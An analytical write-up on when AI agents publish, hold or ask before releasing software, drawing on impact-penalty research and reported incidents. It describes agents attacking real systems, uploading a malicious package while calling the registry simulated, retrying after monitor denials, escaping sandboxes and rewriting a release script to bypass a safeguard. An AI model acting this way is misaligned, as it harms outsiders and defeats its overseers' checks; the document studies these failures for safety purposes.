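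The stepwise baseline removes the reason to withdraw a good release, but AUP with that baseline can discourage the agent from withdrawing a bad one. Suppose two users have lost their work when the agent notices the bug, and the other eight will lose theirs unless it withdraws the release. Because AUP penalises any change, it counts saving those eight users' work as an impact of 8 points. SCALE has fallen to 20, since doing nothing would now leave no users with their work intact. The penalty for withdrawing the release is therefore 8/20, or 0.4, compared with 0.33 for publishing the bug. The agent has already received its task reward, so it leaves the release up.

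Penalising only losses would remove this obstacle, but also the protection against an agent that disables its off-switch, which was the reason for counting gains. A designer could instead reward prompt withdrawals explicitly, but impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need to anticipate such situations.

### Useful releases also have large effects

In the relative reachability calculation, a ten-step rollout gives the good release the same penalty of 0.91 as the faulty one. The formula uses the number of affected users and doesn't distinguish users who lost their work from users who received the fix. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste, so it may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A penalty based on the number of installs would have the same fault, because mlflow-ui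 reached 15 systems, while a routine bug fix to axios would reach that many in about two seconds.

Raising or lowering the weight can't correct this, since it changes the penalty for both releases equally. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range of weights may be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in steps until the agent starts working could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

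Value functions can distinguish good effects from bad, but using them requires deciding how to combine different people's gains and losses. Suppose a release makes nine users slightly better off, by 0.2 each, and wipes out the work of a tenth, who loses 1. The average gain is 0.08, so the basic formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues favours publishing. Their variant that ignores improvements gives an average loss of 0.1. Another variant counts only the effect on whoever ends up worst off, and would penalise the release heavily. Almost every change to a package with millions of users breaks something for somebody, so with a high caring coefficient this last variant would stop nearly all releases, including security fixes.

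Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, where inaction ends in a crash. Similarly, if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a package, users are harmed while the agent waits to publish a fix. A penalty that measures only the distance from inaction penalises the agent for publishing the fix but not for delaying it.

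If a workflow publishes the main branch every night at midnight, the code will be released even if the agent does nothing at 11 p.m. An agent that publishes the same code by hand at 11 p.m. therefore receives almost no penalty. The penalty has to apply to the earlier step that put the code in the main branch, and it will do so only if the rollout used to calculate it continues past midnight.

### Attempts with language-model agents

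Little research has applied these penalties to language-model agents. The closest work is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a group of weaker models and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed outcome. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The adjustment would also come too late if an agent's first bad release did the damage.

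Most recent work classifies the agent's tools instead of simulating the future. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. It argues that once the agent has taken an action from the last two groups, no algorithm can avoid the resulting loss, and that the only way to reduce this loss is to change the tools, for example by postponing irreversible steps, as staged publishing does.

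Classifying tool calls by reversibility still requires deciding whether effects on users count. *POLAR* (2026) scores the reversibility of tool calls from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that the agent can only compensate for gets less, and one with an external side effect gets 0. Someone labelling a registry's tools could reasonably list "unpublish" as the inverse of "publish" and give publishing a high score, while someone thinking of the users would call publishing an external side effect and give it 0. The second label is right for any release that strangers install, but the software can't determine that from the command names.

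*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects in a way that handles publishing better. An action has a side effect if it changes designated outside systems, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't reverse the change alone, freely and at once. Its examples include code deployment. Publishing to npm would often qualify even considering only the registry, because npm's rules may prevent the agent from unpublishing. Effects on installers' machines still count only if someone has designated those machines as outside systems.

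Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested whether a model can learn caution from such labels. They built a simulated office in which every tool had a declared effect, and they classified actions as destructive based on their consequences. Sending an email counted as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples that included asking the user before any destructive step. Before training, the model took 94 destructive steps without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and afterwards it took none.

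The caution carried over poorly to tools the model had not seen. In 547 online-shopping tasks, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, while the two basic trained versions did so 24 and 37 times. These versions had never seen the effect labels, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that they had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Showing the labels and varying the names during training reduced the count only to 19. A model that has learned to ask before sending an email may therefore still publish a package without asking.

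## How language-model agents behave before a harmful publishing action

Claude Mythos 5 published mlflow-ui to PyPI during a run of about 1,880 actions. It chose the plan by about action 70 and published the package around action 1,400, so it had more than a thousand actions in which to reconsider. To find out why it didn't, Anthropic restarted the model at chosen points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw.

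Anthropic's September assessment attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. A model that was only biased would stop once it accepted that its target was real, whereas one that was only reckless would carry on despite accepting this.

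### What the model said about its surroundings

The researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. In the run itself, the model's written reasoning clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of roughly 270, so Anthropic seems to have classified only some of the 1,880 actions.)

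The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly, but nobody asked the model during the run. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, and a model given that context could reasonably react differently.

Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Shortly after choosing the upload plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, although the model had seen nothing that should have reassured it. When it published the package, the figure was near zero.

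If a safeguard had asked the model just before the upload whether anyone could be harmed, the model would therefore almost certainly have said no, although it would probably have given a warning if asked some 1,300 actions earlier.

The model also often took back its admissions. When it conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After a question about its behaviour, and with no new evidence, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most.

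### Evidence that changed the model's beliefs but not its actions

In another experiment, the researchers edited the evidence at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring the network, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They added details, such as security certificate information, that made the surroundings look either more real or more simulated. They then let the model continue for five turns, with a second Claude model inventing the tool outputs.

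When the model saw evidence of a real system at action 67, the share of continuations in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The evidence hardly changed its behaviour. The model acted outside its practice network in about 45% of continuations whichever evidence it saw, and at action 58 that share stayed between 74% and 89%. In one continuation it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

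Only an unambiguous statement changed the model's behavior. When the researchers added one line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, uploads by the original route fell to zero. In 22% of continuations, however, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Mythos 5 distinguished between attacking a real registry and attacking a fake one, but it treated any remaining doubt about whether the registry was real as permission to proceed. That is a bad habit for an agent that can publish, because real registries don't label their responses as real.

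Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers inserted it as a user's message near the points where the model took harmful actions:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The share fell sharply once a single turn intervened, then declined more slowly. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun. The design may exaggerate the decline, though. The turns after the reminder probably came from the original run. If so, the edited transcript showed a model that had already ignored the instruction, and the model may have been continuing that pattern. A reminder given during a live run might stay effective for longer because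 the model could obey it immediately.

Language models graded most of the results of these experiments, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label by hand. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates, since a grader's errors should affect both conditions similarly. The model also continued from a transcript that already contained many of its own bad decisions, so the rates do not measure how often it would make such a plan from a fresh start.

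### Whether the model believed its own explanation

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its researchers also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. However, Anthropic's tests had not revealed how severe this behaviour could become.

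For the September assessment, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions for which the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the translation contained signs that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning did not question whether it was simulated. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. In a separate test, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private notes that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that the model held something back when it expected people to see its answer, but not that it had been lying throughout.

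The model's explanation also misled the monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results.

However, hiding an agent's reasoning from its reviewer can also hide evidence of harm. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, and the monitor caught it only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A reviewer deciding whether to allow an upload could first look at the command alone, then read the agent's explanation.

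Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model can block commands, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic ran only a few such tests and didn't measure how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got past the second model. Auto mode would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because Anthropic had told the second model not to block legitimate exercises and this run looked like one.

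### What stopped the models in the other incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website and users as real, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, and more evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified continuations and in about 67% when researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing or probing anything. A firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero.

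The unreleased research model's target shut down partway through the exercise, which made its task impossible. Anthropic replayed parts of the exercise with the instructions changed to say that the model could end an impossible task without a penalty. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay that began when it found the target gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that began later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real.

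In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented the command for giving up from working. The model eventually broke into other people's systems. A release workflow could create a similar problem if the agent can finish only by publishing something. An agent that finds a failing test needs to be able to end the job without a release, and to know that it can before it starts looking for ways around the test.

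### Simulated replications

Anthropic then built new tests instead of relying on replays. A language model acting as an automated auditor generated a misconfigured security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. In the simulation, the models under test could publish malicious packages, attack other organisations or deceive code reviewers. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took at least one serious action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

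Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as a version, with fewer safeguards, of Claude Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic offers for general use. A second set of tests covered ordinary software, data and operations work that the models could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

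| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications, but its figures show that Sonnet 4.6 left the sandbox more often. The models also rank differently in ordinary work than in security exercises. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. A good result in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, including releasing software.

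The difference between Mythos 5 and the two later models is far too large to be chance. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may differ only by chance, because with 150 runs per model, a rate of about a third has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

Later models also generally did better when the researchers replayed the original transcript. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, Opus 5 declined to go ahead with it in every sample, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Mythos 5 in about 23%. But when the researchers placed Opus 5 at the point where the unreleased research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always continued the attack.

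### Why these rates are hard to read

The 82% figure combines several kinds of harm, so a run in which Mythos 5 only invented a false identity counts as much as one in which it released a malicious package. It therefore doesn't show how often the model would publish malware in comparable jobs. The auditor also adapted to each model and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which Anthropic says probably produced higher rates than a fixed test would.

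It is also unknown how often such conditions occur in ordinary work. As an invented example, if one task in 10,000 were impossible in this way and offered a harmful way out, a rate of 33% would mean about one harmful run in 30,000 tasks. If only one task in a million were like this, the figure would be about one in three million. Without a real frequency, the test can compare models but can't predict the number of incidents.

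One problem is that the models were right about being in a simulation. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it regarded at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying the environment was simulated.

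A model that plays along after spotting a crude simulation may still behave well on the real internet, and the auditor's messages, which a language model wrote, sometimes made the simulation obvious. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation and then attacked a real company. To tell whether a model would behave differently on the real internet, testers would need an environment that a well-behaved model has good reason to think is real, which Anthropic acknowledges is difficult to build.

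### What training may have contributed

Anthropic found no single cause. Its classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes examined, and the rate did not rise during training. For Mythos 5, it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. If training had consistently rewarded this kind of reasoning, the rate should have risen. But the flagged episodes were much milder than the PyPI case. In the most common type, 42% of them, the model broke a rule because it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check.

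In only about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from tasks on simulated websites and applications, some of which had faults that blocked the intended solution.

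The model was also correct about the sandbox in those cases. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That explanation fits the PyPI run, though Anthropic has not shown that these episodes caused the model's behavior in that run.

Faulty training tasks may also teach models to cheat. In August, Anthropic described reviewing its training environments during a month-long freeze in April 2026, when it flagged more than 10% of those in production use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To test the effect of such environments, it trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested did so.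 Training on exploitable tasks can therefore make a model willing to attack outsiders, at least in a simulation, but the experiment does not measure how much such training contributed to the behaviour of Mythos 5.

There is better evidence about what helps. Anthropic has built what it calls alignment environments, which reward a model for respecting limits. In one type, researchers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

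Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the environments made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version. It now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

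The reward penalty for unnecessary questions might also lead a model to ask fewer necessary ones, such as whether a release should go out today. Anthropic made both changes between the two versions, so comparing the versions can't show which change did more damage.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It scored the checkpoint, the resulting model and the released Mythos 5 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios that included publishing a malicious package. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the model trained with the broader set of environments 2.8.

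This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different generations of models, because the two versions had the same history up to that point. But the test was small, and another language model assigned the scores. It also measured how badly the models reasoned in simulations, so the effect on real uploads is unknown.

### How OpenAI trains against destructive actions

OpenAI has trained its coding models to avoid destroying data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines the risk as the deletion or corruption of data, for example when an instruction to "clean the folder" leads to lost files. Earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. On a test of this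 ability, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the previous model.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on a test of whether it avoided overwriting a user's changes, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to prevent such overwriting, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without those instructions while working more independently. Both models scored 0.44 on the stricter measure of finishing the task correctly and overwriting nothing.

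Within a week of the card's publication, OpenAI explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that most of the handful of cases the company had investigated happened when users gave the model full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine the setting for the location of the user's home directory, made an error and deleted the directory itself. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, developers had also reported losing entire production databases.

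A test of whether a model preserves a user's edits would probably not have revealed this fault. The model seems to have treated what it was deleting as temporary, so training it to pause before destructive commands might not have helped either. An agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating a version label as just a label when adding it to a project starts a public release.

### Pausing to ask a person

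OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. Developers can write their own policy, which could require approval for publishing. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations.

The same model's results were less reassuring on a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. Astra is the more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

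| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Publishing resembles external communication more than deletion, because it reaches outsiders who can keep a copy. The row for external communication is therefore more relevant here than the row for destructive actions, which looks the most reassuring. For external communication, the written policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by only about a third, and Astra still had some failures with the policy in place.

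OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees. The company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged responses, a user had asked for an emergency change to go live directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed releases to production only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception. The user had not told Astra to weaken the safeguard. An agent could similarly weaken a rule against releasing on a Friday or without a second person's approval.

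### Whether the tests include publishing

Some of these tests include malicious publishing or something close to it:

| Test | What the agent could do | Does it involve publishing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's overwriting test | Overwrite a user's changes | No |
| OpenAI's workplace tests | Send messages, spend money, delete or expose data | Not as a category of its own |
| OpenAI's planted-target test | Break into a private package registry | The registry is a target, not a place to release code |
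| AISI's test of Astra | Get malicious code into an open-source project | Yes, but a maintainer has to accept the code |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise | Publish a malicious package, among other harms | Yes |

AISI designed its test after models had tried to attack real open-source projects. It gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these attacks, it used false identities and made useful contributions to win a maintainer's trust. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

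That effect lasted much longer than the effect of Anthropic's reminder on Mythos 5. The comparison is loose because the models and exercises were different, but timing may partly explain the gap. Astra had AISI's instruction before it made a plan, while Mythos 5 received Anthropic's reminder after it had started on one. If timing is part of the reason, stating a limit on publishing at the start of a job matters more than repeating it just before the upload.

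AISI also found that Astra often asked for the user's permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. A confirmation step therefore needs to require an answer from a person, as npm's staged publishing does when a human holds the second factor.

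As in Anthropic's replications, Astra sometimes noticed that it was in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. In 9.6% of cases in OpenAI's simulation of employees' tasks, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The larger omission is that both publishing tests concern attacks. Neither test gives an agent legitimate rights to a popular package and a release that might contain a serious bug, then checks whether the agent publishes it, stages it or asks first. Kovalenko and Redchych's training on irreversible office tasks is closer to ordinary caution, but it used tools for sending emails and handling shopping orders. A model could pass all of these tests and still publish a careless update to a package installed on millions of machines.

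### Would training on irreversibility have helped?

Mythos 5 wrote that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be wrong, then dismissed the possibility that PyPI was real. Training that only strengthened its aversion to irreversible actions might therefore have changed nothing, because the model would have applied that aversion to uploads it classified as real and still classified this one as fake.

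Teaching the model to recognise real systems more accurately might not have been enough either. When the resampling experiments made it much more likely to write that its target might be real, it still carried on at about the same rate. Teaching it to treat an upload as real unless someone with the authority to do so has said otherwise fits these results better. Under that rule, a 5% chance that the registry is real is a reason to stop and find out, and the model wouldn't have to settle the question itself from evidence such as certificates and clocks.

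The alignment environments suggest a way to teach this. Researchers could give a model tasks with a registry whose status is unclear and reward it only for leaving the registry alone or checking with a person. However, every practice registry would be simulated, and a model that could tell might learn to be careful only when the simulation is convincing, or learn that uploads never have consequences. Too much of this training could also produce an agent that asks about everything, which is the kind of behaviour that led Anthropic to penalise unnecessary questions.

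The argument against training on irreversibility is weaker for the other incidents. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated its access as permitted. It then called a function that probably deleted a real user's account. A habit of stopping before permanent changes could have prevented that deletion even if the model had still treated its access as permitted.

Ordinary publishing resembles the Opus 4.7 case more than the Mythos 5 one. An agent that maintains a real package for an employer has little reason to think that npm is a simulation. It is more likely to be wrong about whether the release is ready, whether anyone has approved it, or whether its next command will publish anything. Training on irreversible actions might help with the first two mistakes, but to avoid the third, the agent would first have to know what its tools do.

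## When an agent should publish, wait or ask

An agent that knows its next command will publish a release still has to choose between running it, holding the release for a while and asking someone. The expected harm of publishing at once is

p × N × h

where p is the probability that the release is harmful, N is the number of installs before the registry withdraws it, and h is the average harm per install. Holding the release for D hours so that someone can review it is worthwhile if

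s × p × N × h > M × b + C

Here s is the share of harmful releases that the review would catch. M is the number of installs of the older release during those D hours, b is the loss per install from not getting the new one, and C is the cost of the reviewer's time.

The cases below use invented values for most of these quantities. In all of them, a harmful release causes eight hours of repair work per install, and a full review takes 15 minutes.

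### A routine update to a popular package

Suppose an agent maintains a package as popular as LiteLLM, which had 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined its malicious releases in March 2026. If one release in 1,000 is harmful, publishing immediately leads to an average of 119 harmful installs per release, or 952 hours of repairs at eight hours each. All of that harm comes from the one bad release, which reaches 119,000 installs.

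A two-hour hold with a review that catches half of harmful releases prevents about 60 of the 119 installs, which saves 476 hours. During the hold, at 780 installs a minute, about 94,000 installs get the older release. The 476 hours saved equal about 18 seconds for each of those installs, so the hold is worthwhile unless the new release would save people more than 18 seconds per install. A fix for a frequent crash might save that much, but clearer error messages probably wouldn't.

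This value of N comes from malware, and people may take longer to notice an accidental bug. If the registry withdrew the release only after a day, N would be about 1.1 million and the threshold would rise from 18 seconds to almost three minutes.

### A new package that nobody uses

mlflow-ui had 15 installs in 18 minutes, and Anthropic believes that all of them came from security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. If an agent publishes an honest new package with the same N and a p of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.015 harmful installs, or about seven minutes of repairs. A review that catches half of harmful releases saves less than four minutes and takes 15, so the agent may as well publish.

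The reviewer's time is the deciding factor in this case. Otherwise, a package's popularity makes little difference to the rule, because N and M both grow with the number of people who install it. With ten times as many users, a bad release harms ten times as many people, but ten times as many also wait for a good one. Popularity is therefore a good reason to spend time on a review, but it does little to justify a longer hold.

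The low figure also depends on the package not being malicious. mlflow-ui was malicious, so its p was close to 1. The rule leaves out the burden on the registry itself. If staff spent one minute on each of the 2,000 packages in the RubyGems flood, they would work 33 hours, even if nobody installed any of them. An agent's operator would have to include that burden in the calculation or limit how many packages the agent may create.

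### An urgent security fix

Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Suppose an agent has a fix for a flaw like that, and one in every 1,000 installs of the older release leads to a break-in that does as much damage as a harmful install. Holding the fix for two hours would then allow about 94 break-ins while preventing 60 harmful installs, so publishing at once would be better.

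A ten-minute hold is better still. It affects only 7,800 installs, which means about eight break-ins, so it is worthwhile if a quick review catches at least 7% of harmful releases. A review that catches 30% prevents 36 harmful installs. A reviewer probably finds more problems per minute in the first few minutes, while running the tests and looking for files that don't belong, than in the rest of the review.

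Fixing a security flaw is not enough reason for a release to skip the full review. In those six months, VulnCheck counted 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited, equal to about 1.4% of the number published. If the chance that anyone is attacking this flaw is only 1.4%, the two-hour hold causes an expected 1.3 break-ins instead of 94, and the full review is worthwhile again. The 1.4% figure is rough because attackers will exploit some of the newly published flaws later.

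Estimates of how quickly attackers act also vary. VulnCheck found that 23% of the exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day of publication, but the median was 80 days. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days for 2025, measured to when the US government added a flaw to its list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's median is longer partly because about 30% of the flaws it counted had been published more than a year before attackers used them. An agent should therefore look for evidence of attacks on the particular flaw instead of relying on an average.

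### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists worked out the reasoning behind this rule for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are not risk-averse.

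Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone now will learn more before the second period and can then choose the better use. Let A be the second-period value of preserving the land and B the value of developing it, both uncertain today. Waiting for the information gives an average value of E[max(A, B)], where E means the average over all possible outcomes. Choosing today on the basis of averages gives max(E[A], E[B]). The difference,

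E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

is called the option value. It is never negative, because a planner who knows the outcome can always do at least as well as one who has to guess.

Suppose a good release is worth 1, a harmful one is worth −500, and the probability p that a release is harmful is 1 in 1,000. Publishing is worth about 0.5 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would publish. If waiting would certainly reveal a harmful release, the average rises to about 1. The option value is the difference of 0.5, which equals the expected harm of publishing at once (0.001 × 500). A review that catches only a share s of harmful releases captures that share of the option value, which gives the left side of the decision rule. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reaches the same kind of rule for business investment, in which a firm should invest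 only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

The first hours after an upload fit this theory because malware scanners can return results within minutes. If scanners and reviewers have found nothing after a day, waiting another day will probably reveal less than the first day did.

The theory also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not the decision-maker acts. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear when only the irreversible step produces the information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, a week in a queue won't reveal a bug that appears only on unusual machines the maintainer doesn't have. A trial release such as 8.4.0-beta.1 can reveal it while keeping N small, because npm's ordinary version ranges skip such versions and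 only volunteers install them.

Fisher's planner weighs everyone's gains and losses, but an operator who weighs only its own will publish too early, because strangers bear most of the harm. Waiting can cause permanent harm too. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only forward. A user whose machine is broken into while a release is on hold can't get the stolen data back, so the rule has to give that harm full weight.

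### When the registry might not be real

Mythos 5 at one point put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If an agent doubts that a registry is real, the expected harm of publishing is

(chance that the registry is real) × p × N × h

For a package that is malicious by design, p is about 1, so the first two factors multiply to 0.05. For the routine update, the registry is certainly real and p is 1 in 1,000, so they multiply to 0.001. With the same N and h, the malicious upload is therefore 50 times as risky. It would still be 10 times as risky if the chance that the registry is real were only 1%. The model would need to be 99.9% sure that the registry was fake to bring the risk down to the routine level.

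Waiting would have done little harm. If the registry was fake, no user needed the package, and waiting would only have delayed a security exercise. The agent could have found out whether the registry was real with one message to the people running the exercise.

The rule is also easy to defeat if the agent itself estimates the probability that the registry is real, because an agent whose reasoning favours continuing can make any upload look acceptable by lowering that estimate. Anthropic replayed the part of another incident in which its unreleased research model had debated whether the internet was real. In 75% of replays, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. The operator should therefore set the probability to 1 unless it has confirmed that the registry is a test copy.

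### When many copies make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 maintainers ask copies of the same model to make a similar routine change, and each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful releases is one, whether the copies' mistakes are independent or identical. Independent mistakes will usually lead to no more than two or three harmful releases, but if the mistakes are identical, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 releases are harmful.

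One administrator who needed a minute per release would take almost 17 hours to withdraw them all. The average exposure time would rise from two and a half hours to about 11, so the expected total harm would be more than four times as high as with independent mistakes. Staff might recognise the pattern and withdraw the releases in bulk, but people who approve releases one at a time can't see the other 999, so they underestimate this risk.

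*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidance for its model's behaviour, warns that errors can be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs mistook the same real company for their fictional target. Anthropic grouped these runs because they had all gone wrong, so they show that the mistake can repeat but not how often.

Correlated mistakes also weaken review by other copies of the model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculate how many independent judges n copies are worth as

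n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more copies barely raises that figure. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of copies rose from five to 40. Between different families of small models, the correlation was about 0.40, which makes ten judges from different families equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful releases. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.40 they would both miss about 10%, and with 0.70 about 15%. At the 0.70 correlation, a second copy of the same model would catch only about a quarter of the harmful releases the first one missed.

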